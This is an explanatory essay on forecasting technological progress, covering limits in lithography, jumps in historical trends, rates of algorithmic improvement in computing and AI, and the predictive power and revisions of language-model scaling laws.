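Henderson thought the experts had treated the current performance of lenses, coatings and factories as permanent because they had worked with it for so long. She also pointed out that if X-rays had taken over on schedule, historians could easily have explained the outcome by writing that optical lithography ran out of usable wavelengths, as the formula implied. A technology that its makers abandon early can therefore appear to have reached a physical limit.

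Forecasts of limits are sometimes right. To judge one, it helps to list what the calculation holds fixed and ask whether anyone could change it. Nobody could change the speed of sound. Engineers could have reduced leakage in transistors by cooling them, but hardly any customers would have wanted a desktop computer that needed refrigeration. In lithography, lens makers, chemists and chipmakers could each change a different value in the calculation, and most of them had good commercial reasons to try. Insiders know the current values best but may be the least likely to question them, especially those controlled by someone in another industry.

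### Does a new paradigm break the trend?

Richard Foster, a management consultant, gave the standard account in a 1986 book, arguing that progress in a technology follows an S-curve, much like the one Perez drew, and levels off near a physical limit. His example was the sailing ship, whose top speed depends on how efficiently sails can turn wind into motion. But Foster's curve plots progress against effort, so on a chart against time a technology can seem to level off just because companies stop investing in it. Foster advised companies that see the limit coming to move to the next technology, which starts its own S-curve.

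Lithography fitted the S-curve well in hindsight, but the curve did not help predict where the limit would be. Clayton Christensen found the same for disk drive components, which often improved dramatically after engineers had thought them close to a limit. He added that a company's forecast of a limit could come true because the company then moved its money to a competing technology.

A series of S-curves can add up to a steady trend. Suppose a new technology takes over every 15 years, and each has a performance ceiling 100 times as high as the last. Performance then grows by an average of 36% a year, and the transitions between technologies may be hard to see on a logarithmic chart. But Foster's theory gives no reason to expect that the ceilings will be evenly spaced or that replacements will arrive on time. If one came ten years late, performance could stay flat for most of a decade.

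The futurist Ray Kurzweil has claimed that computing did follow a path of this kind. On his chart, the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys grows exponentially or faster throughout the twentieth century, across five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He concluded that the growth does not depend on any one of them and will continue after integrated circuits reach their limit.

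According to the National Research Council's history, each change, from relays to tubes, then to transistors, then to integrated circuits, made computing cheaper and faster and reduced the energy it needed. In Nordhaus's data, however, the cost of computing fell at different rates with different families of devices.

The main objection is that Kurzweil assembled the series after he knew how it had turned out. Every technology on his chart succeeded, whereas a chart drawn in 1980 might have shown superconducting computers as the next step. Even the number five is a choice, since he could have counted the move to CMOS in the 1980s, which solved a serious problem by using a different kind of circuit, as a separate technology. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* made the same complaint about histories of technology in general, objecting to writers who choose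 the time window and the measure to suit a story.

The years since Kurzweil published his chart around 2000 are a fairer test, because he had committed to a measure by then. Computing has continued to get cheaper despite the end of Dennard scaling. But nearly all of it still runs on integrated circuits, so the falling cost is evidence that the fifth technology lasted, and provides little evidence about whether a sixth will arrive in time.

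### How often do trends jump?

A list of trends that nobody had chosen for their smoothness would be better. For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it expanded until 2020, AI Impacts instead looked for jumps, to learn how likely AI was to improve abruptly. AI Impacts (2019) collected around ninety suggestions, including answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. Because they favored cases that looked abrupt, their counts of jumps are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate.

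They measured each jump by how many years early it came. For a linear trend that had been rising by $r$ a year, the size of the jump is

$$\frac{q_{\text{new}} - q_{\text{old}}}{r} - \text{years elapsed}$$

If a quantity that had been rising by 2 units a year went from 600 to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. The researchers recorded jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand out.

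They found 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events caused those 14:

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
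| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

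About a third of the trends had at least one large and robust jump. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

The size of some jumps ahead of trend depends heavily on the trend assumed. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years early if the size of ships was growing exponentially. But the warships used for comparison had been growing faster than exponentially, and on the curve that fits them best, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The choice of measure matters too. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were more cost-effective.

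Measuring jumps in years also makes them rare in fast-moving fields. To be ten years early, a quantity that grows 1% a year needs to rise only about 10% at once, while one that doubles every two years, like the number of transistors on a chip, needs to rise 32-fold. A sudden fourfold gain would upset most plans that companies base on such a trend, but AI Impacts would not have counted it. AI Impacts also looked only for jumps forward, so it would not have counted the slowdown in clock rates either.

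Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looked for what the jumps had in common. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Four of the ten events concerned speed across the Atlantic, and Grace suggests a cause for two of them. Early airplanes were about as fast as ocean liners but could not fly far enough to cross the ocean, so for years they got faster without affecting the record for crossing it. By 1919, when an airplane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Missiles overtook airplanes in the same way in 1957. Grace thinks that someone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, which suggests that forecasters can anticipate some jumps if they know which other technology to follow.

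New technology often caused no jump. The capacity of communication lines, measured as the amount of data multiplied by the distance it travels, grew without a ten-year jump from 1840 to 2015, although engineers moved from telegraph wires to optical fiber. Chess programs and image recognition, the two AI trends in the study, also had no jump of that size.

The airspeed record is the most telling case because it covers Constant's own example, the switch from propellers to turbojets, which is perhaps the best-known change of paradigm in engineering. Between 1903 and 1976 the record had only one jump of more than ten years' progress, in 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, reached a speed 19 years ahead of the earlier trend. Jets had been flying for well over a decade by then, so the jump happened within the new paradigm, and the switch itself caused no jump of that size.

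After 1956 the airspeed record also rose faster, by 129 miles per hour a year instead of 16. Grace found at least one sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, such a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds up, the new rate is a bigger problem for forecasters than the jump. After a jump alone, they can move the trend line up and keep its slope. But a forecaster who did that with the airspeed record in 1956 would have fallen behind by another 113 miles per hour every year.

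## Do algorithms improve steadily or in jumps?

On the standard problems of computer science, algorithms have improved in jumps more often than hardware has. This is to be expected, because an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem, can improve as soon as someone has a better idea, and anyone with a computer can then use it. By contrast, engineers needed years to design and build the aircraft behind each airspeed record.

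### Textbook algorithms

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, compiled the history of 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks and more than 1,100 research papers. A family contains all the exact methods for solving one problem, such as sorting a list. A new method counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For example, sorting $n$ items by comparing each with every other takes about $n^2$ steps, while the best methods take about $n \log_2 n$. For a million items, this reduces the number of steps from about a trillion to about 20 million, a 50,000-fold gain.

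The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grows exponentially with one that needs far fewer steps. One example is finding the best binary search tree, an arrangement of data that makes common searches fast. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced this to about $n^3$ steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker reduced it to about $n \log n$. Fifty years later, Hu and Tucker's method was still the best exact one.

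Yearly averages can make jumps look like steady progress. An algorithm family that improves a thousandfold once in 40 years improves by an average of 19% a year, even though it improved in only one of those years. Sherry and Thompson contrasted the smooth gains from Moore's law with the "large, but infrequent improvements" in algorithms.

The gain from better algorithms also depends on the size of the problem. In nearest-neighbor search, finding the stored item most similar to a given one, better algorithms made the search 15 times faster for 100 items and about 4 million times faster for 100 million items. The median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for problems of size one thousand, 15% for one million and 28% for one billion. Only 18% of families improved faster than hardware at the smallest of these sizes, compared with 43% at the largest. A rate of algorithmic progress is therefore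 hard to interpret without a problem size, and the same is true in AI.

Improvements have also become rarer. Researchers improved 34% of known algorithm families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades. The easy ideas may have run out, or researchers may have moved on to approximate methods. Some families could not be improved further because they had already reached a mathematical limit, though limits on chips are seldom known so exactly. For example, mathematicians have proved that no method based on comparing items can sort a list of $n$ items in fewer than about $n \log n$ steps.

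### Could anyone have predicted the exponent of matrix multiplication?

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of $n$ to which any method can reduce the number of operations for very large matrices. It cannot be lower than 2, because the answer has $n^2$ entries and the computer has to write each one.

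Volker Strassen found the first improvement in 1969. If each matrix is split into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight block multiplications, while Strassen's needs seven. Applying his method recursively to the blocks gives an exponent of $\log_2 7$, or about 2.81. By 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered it to 2.376. Over the next 34 years, researchers lowered it only to 2.371.

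On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. It had published the faster method in October, and the November paper added a proof that no method can do better. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

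Extrapolation would have failed badly here. The exponent fell by about 0.02 a year from 1969 to 1990, and at that rate it would have reached 2 around 2008. At its average rate of decline from 1990 to 2024, it would take about another thousand years to reach 2.25.

Experts could predict progress somewhat better. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the leading approach, even with a wide range of variations, could never bring the exponent below about 2.31. Specialists therefore had good reason to think that progress would nearly stop until somebody found a different approach, but they could not tell when that would happen. Those who had expected the leading approach to reach an exponent of 2 were wrong.

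A jump in the exponent may not make any computer faster, because the exponent leaves out constant factors. Sherry and Thompson note that these constants were so large for Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm and its successors that nobody had implemented those algorithms. They found that this was unusual, and that constants had not grown systematically in the algorithm families they could check. Even with equal constants, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 reduces the number of operations by a factor of only about five for matrices with a million rows.

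### Estimating algorithmic progress in AI

Nobody can prove how many operations it takes to train a good language model, so researchers estimate algorithmic progress from models that already exist. The simplest way is to pick a level of performance and track the least training compute needed to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition in 2020 and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

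There are often only a handful of models at any one level, which makes such estimates noisy. The alternative is to fit one formula to many models at once. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = a + b \log_{10} C + c\,t$$

where $C$ is training compute, $t$ is the release date in years, $b$ is the gain from ten times as much compute and $c$ is the yearly gain at constant compute. To get the same score one year later, a developer needs $\log_{10} C$ to be lower by $c/b$. Algorithmic progress is therefore $10^{c/b}$-fold a year.

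Suppose that ten times as much compute adds 5 points to a model's score, and that scores at constant compute rise by 3 points a year. A year of algorithmic progress then raises scores as much as multiplying compute by $10^{3/5}$, or about 4. If ten times as much compute adds only 3 points, the same yearly rise is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10. The estimate thus depends heavily on how much compute raises scores, which is hard to measure because developers with more compute may also have better methods.

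Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a more detailed formula of this kind to the losses of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every 8 months, with an interval of about 2 to 22 months. The central estimate corresponds to 2.8-fold progress a year and about 22,000-fold over the whole period. But the interval corresponds to anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, so it shows little more than that progress was faster than in chips.

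In December 2025 Ho and other colleagues published *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which put many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated progress at about sixfold a year. In a later review of the evidence for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The error bars on published estimates for pretraining alone ran from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

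His review gives several reasons for the disagreement. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and models score near 100% on benchmarks within a few years. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that, because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated. Most studies also leave out much of the progress in post-training, the stage after pretraining in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions, which makes their estimates too low. Estimates based on benchmarks may instead be too high if developers tune their models to the tests.

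Ho still thought that progress of several-fold a year was likely, because different methods pointed to it. One check compared GPT-3, from 2020, with a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025 and had trained with about the same amount of compute. The newer model did much better on a test of general knowledge, which implied progress of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

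A tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs are not that different.

To find the source of the gains, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with one modern technique removed at a time and measured how much more compute each needed to reach the same loss. Most techniques reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change in basic model design since 2012, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this small scale. Multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7, so the savings partly overlapped.

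Researchers found the missing gains when they varied the amount of compute. They compared transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one piece at a time and keeps a running summary, while a transformer compares all the pieces with one another directly. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

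A short calculation shows why the advantage grows. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove is $A\,C^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and $B\,C^{-\beta}$ for the new one, with $\beta$ larger than $\alpha$. If the new design needs compute $C'$ to match what the old one achieves with $C$, then setting the two losses equal gives

$$\frac{C}{C'} = k\,C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

where $k$ is a constant. The efficiency gain is a power of compute, so it keeps growing as developers train larger models, even if nobody invents anything else.

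A single jump can look like a smooth trend if its benefit grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues took a series of modern transformers whose training compute grew about 4-fold a year. The models' efficiency rose by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stayed at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a change in how developers divide compute between larger models and more data contributed another factor of 3.7. Jared Kaplan and colleagues had favored larger models in 2020, but researchers at DeepMind showed in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size. Together, the transformer and the new division of compute made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that progress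 came more in jumps than a smooth exponential trend implies.

Ho and colleagues had given the transformer a smaller role, crediting it with about a sevenfold gain. That is 20% of all algorithmic gains on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. (Gundlach and colleagues cite the same study for a 60-fold gain, which would be about 40%.) Ho and colleagues also found no clear slowdown in the years after the transformer appeared. This could mean that its advantage kept growing with compute, but a steady supply of smaller inventions would look the same in their data.

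The main weakness of the experiments is their small size. The largest model had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their LSTM results to training runs about 100,000 times as large as those they had tested. Few researchers have studied how to scale up an LSTM, so a better-tuned one might have stayed closer to the transformer's performance. Gundlach and colleagues' total was also 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

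How much this inflates an estimate depends on when researchers measure the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company uses $10^{25}$ operations for its 2025 model and three times as many for its 2026 model. With its 2025 methods, it would have needed $10^{26}$ operations to match the newer model, so it records a gain of about 3.3-fold. If it tested both sets of methods at the 2025 level of compute, the gain might be 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks that companies probably compare methods every few months, so growing compute adds only a little to each estimate. The distortion is much larger in academic studies that use a 2012 design as the baseline.

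### Evidence for many small improvements

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a detailed record of progress since the transformer. Contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup.

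The average record cut the time by about 4%. Some records came from original research, such as Muon, a new procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Chinese developers later used Muon for the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But ideas of little or moderate depth account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold speedup. One contestant gained 30% by switching to a newly released software library. Rating the depth of ideas is subjective, and the contest keeps no record of failed ideas. Still, this looks much like normal progress, with enough small steps for luck to average out.

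The 31-fold figure overstates the rate of invention. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software account for a factor of 6.7, and ideas that originated in the contest for a factor of about 1.6. Over the longer period since GPT-2 came out in 2019, the number of operations needed to train such a model has fallen only about 1.6-fold a year. The contest also fixes the training text and roughly the size of the model, so it doesn't measure gains from better data or gains that appear only in large models.

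Better data may have mattered more than better model design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected a typical model recipe and a typical public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. In 2019, one widely used dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. By 2025, developers were filtering text from the whole web using models trained to predict which pages would help.

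The two factors were largely independent, so multiplying them gives a total gain of about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful filtering because they can absorb more low-quality text. They also argue that measuring progress by compute savings undervalues research on model design, much of which made larger training runs possible.

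These results do not contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han began in 2019, when GPT-2 was already a transformer, whereas Gundlach and colleagues began with the LSTM and did not test data at all. Since the studies cover different periods and kinds of progress, their yearly rates are not estimates of the same quantity:

| Study | What it covers | Period | Progress per year |
|---|---|---|---|
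| Hernandez and Brown | image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | language models, by loss | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | model design and scaling, without data | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | recipes and data for small models | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | language models, by combined benchmarks | published 2025 | about 6-fold |
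| Ho's review for Epoch AI | all training, including post-training | best guess | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

The highest rates come from the broadest measures, which include more of what developers do after pretraining. They are also the hardest to verify by experiment.

### Algorithms or compute?

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high.

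This seems to conflict with the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that growth in compute had probably contributed more than better algorithms. Over roughly the same decade, training compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude and algorithmic efficiency by a little over four. Compute therefore accounted for about 60% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

Both findings can be right, since they cover different years. If compute grows $g$-fold a year and algorithmic progress is $a$-fold, the share due to algorithms is

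$$\frac{\ln a}{\ln a + \ln g}$$

With compute growing 4-fold a year, algorithms supply 44% of the growth if they improve 3-fold a year and 62% if they improve 10-fold. Their share would be higher at a company that increased its compute more slowly. Outsiders cannot calculate the share for Anthropic, because an upper limit on the size of most models is not enough to work out how fast its compute grew.

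Another difference is that Ho and colleagues studied loss, while Kaplan was writing about capabilities, which also improve with post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A study of loss would have shown almost no progress between them.

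Kaplan's statement may not apply to every developer or even to every Claude model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest ones could have used more compute.

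Researchers cannot always separate the contributions of algorithms and compute. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, the extra gain needs both the invention and the larger training run, and any division of the credit is partly arbitrary. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress even at a company that trains its models cheaply.

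### Forecasting with an uncertain rate

Forecasters often combine the two trends into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. It is the amount of compute a developer would have needed with the old methods. The following example is illustrative and assumes that training compute grows 4-fold a year, a little below Epoch AI's estimate of the recent trend:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | After two years |
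|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 144-fold |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 40,000-fold |

The difference between 3-fold and 10-fold annual progress becomes an 11-fold difference in effective compute after two years. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, since a 1,600-fold increase would take about three years at the slower rate instead of two.

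Faster growth in effective compute does not always mean faster improvement in models, because estimates of algorithmic progress depend on how much extra compute raises scores. In the earlier example, scores rose 3 points a year at constant compute. If ten times as much compute adds 5 points, then growing compute 4-fold a year adds 3 more, for a total of 6 points a year. If ten times as much compute adds only 3 points, the total is 4.8. Scores rise more slowly in the second case, even though effective compute grows 40-fold a year rather than 16-fold. If both trends continue, a forecaster can predict scores by extrapolating them directly, without knowing how much each trend contributed.

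The share of algorithmic progress that depends on scale matters when compute growth changes. Suppose that algorithmic progress has been 3-fold a year, but that a factor of 1.6 of this came from using existing inventions at a larger scale. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would fall to 1.9-fold a year. After two years, effective compute would have grown 3.5-fold, rather than the 9-fold expected by a forecaster who treated the two trends as independent. Limits on power, chips or money would then slow both compute growth and algorithmic progress, so forecasts of the two would tend to err in the same direction.

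Small improvements to recipes and data are probably the most predictable part of algorithmic progress, as long as developers keep finding them at a similar rate. Large inventions can't be predicted this way. A new design's importance may also be hard to recognize at first, because its advantage may be slight in small experiments and obvious only after a large training run. That delay would make the jump look more gradual in the data, and it would give close observers some warning that forecasts based on the old design would soon be too low.

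The history is too short to estimate reliably how often such inventions occur. If they arrive at random and there was one comparable to the transformer in the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, the simplest estimate gives a 37% chance of another within five years. But because that estimate rests on a single case, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 92%.

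## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

AI developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will improve their models, as long as they keep the same design. They use scaling laws, which are formulas that give pretraining loss from model size, the amount of text and training compute. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from 2025, cost around $200 million, and a company cannot afford many trial runs at that price. Engineers instead train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and extend it to the size they want. Managers can then judge whether the predicted improvement is worth the money. If the large run's loss is above the curve, engineers know to look for a fault.

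Scaling is the clearest case in AI of normal progress under shared expectations. Training a larger model resembles solving one of Kuhn's puzzles, because researchers know roughly what result to expect before they start.

Three claims about scaling laws are easily confused. The first is that loss is predictable while the recipe (the model's design, training text and training method) stays fixed, and the evidence for this is strong. The second is that loss remains predictable when developers change the recipe, for which there is little evidence. The third is that loss predicts what the finished model can do, for which the evidence is mixed.

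### How researchers arrived at the formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these lowers loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Design details, such as the number of layers, hardly mattered within a wide range, so a forecaster could ignore most of them. For a fixed amount of compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model on a relatively modest amount of text and stopping well before its loss leveled off.

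Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), that data should grow as fast as model size. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens (short pieces of text). To test their conclusion, they trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tests than both Gopher and a model with 530 billion parameters, more than seven times Chinchilla's size.

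The bad advice of 2020 has at least two explanations. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which favors large models trained for few steps. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes the error mainly to how they counted parameters. They left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into numbers. In a small model this table can hold a large share of the parameters, so leaving it out distorts the trend. In both explanations, a choice that seemed harmless in small experiments led developers to build models much too big for their data.

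### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarized their results in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The constants $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how large these two terms are and how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

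The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives

$$L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

Training takes about $6ND$ operations, or $5.9 \times 10^{23}$ in this case. Suppose a developer has ten times as much compute and splits the increase evenly. Both $N$ and $D$ then grow by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the loss becomes

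$$L = 1.69 + 0.0565 + 0.1182 \approx 1.865$$

Ten times the compute thus lowers the loss by 0.072, which reduces perplexity by 7%, from about 6.9 to 6.5. The formula does not predict how this improvement changes what the model can do, which determines whether it is worth ten times the money.

The same constants can be used to calculate how much following the 2020 advice raised the loss. A model with four times Chinchilla's parameters and a quarter of its training text, which is roughly how DeepMind trained Gopher, has a predicted loss of about 1.983. Using Chinchilla's split instead lowers the loss by 0.046 with the same compute, which is almost two thirds of the reduction that a tenfold increase in compute would bring.

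### The refit of 2024

The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the original paper, where each dot's position gave a model's size and compute, and its color gave the loss to within about 0.01. Fitting the formula to 240 of these models gave $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $B = 2085.43$, $\alpha = 0.3478$ and $\beta = 0.3658$.

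One warning sign was that the published formula gave an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with their other two methods of estimation. Compute depends on the product of $N$ and $D$, so at the best split, 1% more text should reduce the loss as much as 1% more parameters. In the worked example, the published constants give a reduction of 0.00046 for text and 0.00028 for parameters, which would mean that Chinchilla had too little text for its size. With the new constants, both reductions are about 0.00028.

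Hoffmann and colleagues also reported an implausibly narrow confidence interval for one exponent, from 0.454 to 0.455, which would have taken about 600,000 training runs to establish. After the replication appeared, they confirmed that their fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. The published paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which made the fit even worse.

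The next table compares the two sets of constants, starting from Chinchilla and splitting any extra compute evenly:

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Loss, published constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 10 | 1.865 | 1.921 |
| 100 | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 1,000 | 1.778 | 1.863 |

A developer who relied on the published constants would have overestimated the benefit of the first tenfold increase in compute by more than a third. At 100 times Chinchilla's compute, these constants give a loss below 1.817, the refit's lower limit for models of this kind.

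Scaling-law formulas that agree closely on models already trained can still diverge for larger ones. In statistics, the Rashomon effect occurs when many different models fit the same data about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) applies this idea to scaling laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to check their results.

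*Skaling* (2026) measured how much worse the forecasts get further from the range of data used to fit them. On one large set of training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues' formula explained 99.5% of the variation in loss, but its error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A rival formula, in which the effects of model size and data interact, was much more accurate than Hoffmann's near the fitted range, but its error far from that range was about as large as Hoffmann's.

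The advice to increase model size and data together has held up better than the fitted constants. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis in several ways and found that the advice still held. Finding a good split of compute between model size and data is easier than predicting the loss, because small departures from the best split raise the loss only slightly.

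### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

A fair test of a scaling law is to predict a large run before seeing any of its results. OpenAI reported such a test in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Engineers could not tune a model of that size by trial and error, so they worked on training methods that behaved in the same way at every scale. They trained small models with these methods and fitted the curve

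$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. This is a simpler relative of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. If model size and data grow together and both exponents are near 0.35, each tenfold increase in compute shrinks both penalties by about a third, so a single term can stand for the two of them.

Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's own codebase, which it had kept out of the training text. It based the prediction on small models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and used no partial results from the GPT-4 run. The prediction was highly accurate.

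This is only one case, and OpenAI chose to publish it after seeing the result. A developer whose prediction had failed might have said nothing. Still, a curve that holds across a factor of 10,000 in compute is much better evidence than a good fit to past data. Few of the hardware forecasts in earlier sections reached so far ahead, perhaps because OpenAI controlled nearly everything that affected the outcome, whereas chip prices depend on suppliers, competitors and customers.

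### What happens when the recipe changes?

The small models in OpenAI's test shared GPT-4's training method. A different method or different text would have produced a different curve. Besiroglu and colleagues mention a study that found developers with higher-quality text should use fewer tokens per parameter. A new model design can even change the exponents, as happened when transformers replaced LSTMs.

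Developers can train a new series of small models for each new recipe, so they usually have a scaling law before the large run. But this only works once someone has invented the recipe, so an engineer in 2022 could not have fitted a curve to the methods of 2026.

Commercial goals can change too. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Companies also pay to run their models, so they often train a small model, which is cheaper to run, on far more text than the rule suggests. A formula with separate terms for $N$ and $D$ can still predict such a model's loss, but only if it holds for combinations of $N$ and $D$ that researchers have seldom tested.

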